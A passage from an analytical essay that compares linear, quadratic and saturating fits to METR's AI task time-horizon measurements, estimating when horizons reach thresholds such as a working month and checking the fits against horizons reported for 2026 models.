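| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The figure of 125 years comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts use it as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding. The linear and quadratic trends reach it 31 months apart. Each interval is calculated as if its trend had the right shape, so none of them includes the uncertainty about shape.

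Moss's "month" also appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the 167-hour working month that METR uses. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon at the end of 2025 of about 4 hours with a 730-hour month, but less than an hour with a 167-hour one. Only the first is compatible with METR's measurements. On the linear trend, the horizon would reach a working month around December 2027, nine months earlier than the table might suggest and about a year and a half before the date Kwa and colleagues got from their slower trend.

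Only the linear trend has a single doubling time. With a quadratic trend, the log horizon is a + bt + ct² and the doubling time at time t is

12/(b + 2ct) months

Moss doesn't give b and c in these units, but a curve through the two dates from Moss's quadratic trend and a horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 has b ≈ 2.6 and c ≈ 0.3, with t in years from September 2024. On this curve, the doubling time is about 4.6 months in September 2024, 3.6 months at the end of 2025 and 2.1 months in December 2029. The doubling time of 4.3 months therefore assumes a linear trend, and the other shapes fit the same runs about as well.

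A joint model fitted to only about 15 AI models can't determine the shape of the trend. Moss writes that "your priors rule here", which seems right for forecasts several years ahead.

Some reasons for preferring one shape of trend over another don't come from the measured horizons. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must at some point be faster than exponential. They also expected substantial automation of AI research to speed up progress once horizons reached tens of hours, but limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. None of this specifically implies a quadratic curve, and Moss describes the choice of a quadratic as somewhat arbitrary.

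An S-curve is especially hard to estimate before growth has slowed. METR argues that its early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, nevertheless fitted an S-curve directly to METR's horizons, measured in minutes. As in the later version, the few longest horizons largely determine the result, so the fit provides very little evidence about whether earlier growth was exponential.

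### Early forecasts and later AI models

AI models released after these fits were made test them better than scores on the old data do. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a line to earlier frontier AI models and compares it with later ones, but notes that even a good match can't validate the future path.

Moss doesn't give forecasts for 2026, but the linear trend and the approximate quadratic curve above imply these horizons:

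| Date | Linear | Quadratic | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Early May 2026 | 8 hours | 9 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| 20 November 2026 | 22 hours | 40 hours | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

Moss's trend describes typical AI models in the data, while the reported horizons belong to the strongest ones, so the November 2026 figure may favor the quadratic curve less than it seems to. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, was already 0.7 doublings above the linear trend when it came out. The November figure was 0.9 doublings above it, so the gap had hardly grown.

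Comparing growth avoids most of this problem. The time horizon doubled 2.9 times between Opus 4.5 and the 40 hours reported a year later, or once every 4.1 months. The linear trend implies 2.8 doublings over the same period, and the quadratic trend implies 3.6. The observed growth is closer to the linear trend, but each horizon could easily be wrong by half a doubling or more, and the two horizons come from different task suites. The rate reported for the new suite, 3.3 doublings a year, is between the rates implied by the linear and quadratic trends.

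These results don't rule out Moss's saturating curve either, since its ceiling could be anywhere below a month and 40 hours is well short of that.

The linear and quadratic curves will be easier to tell apart by November 2027, when they imply horizons of about 150 and 730 hours, a gap of 2.3 doublings. Even a measurement as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6 would probably distinguish them, provided METR has enough tasks that take people weeks or months.
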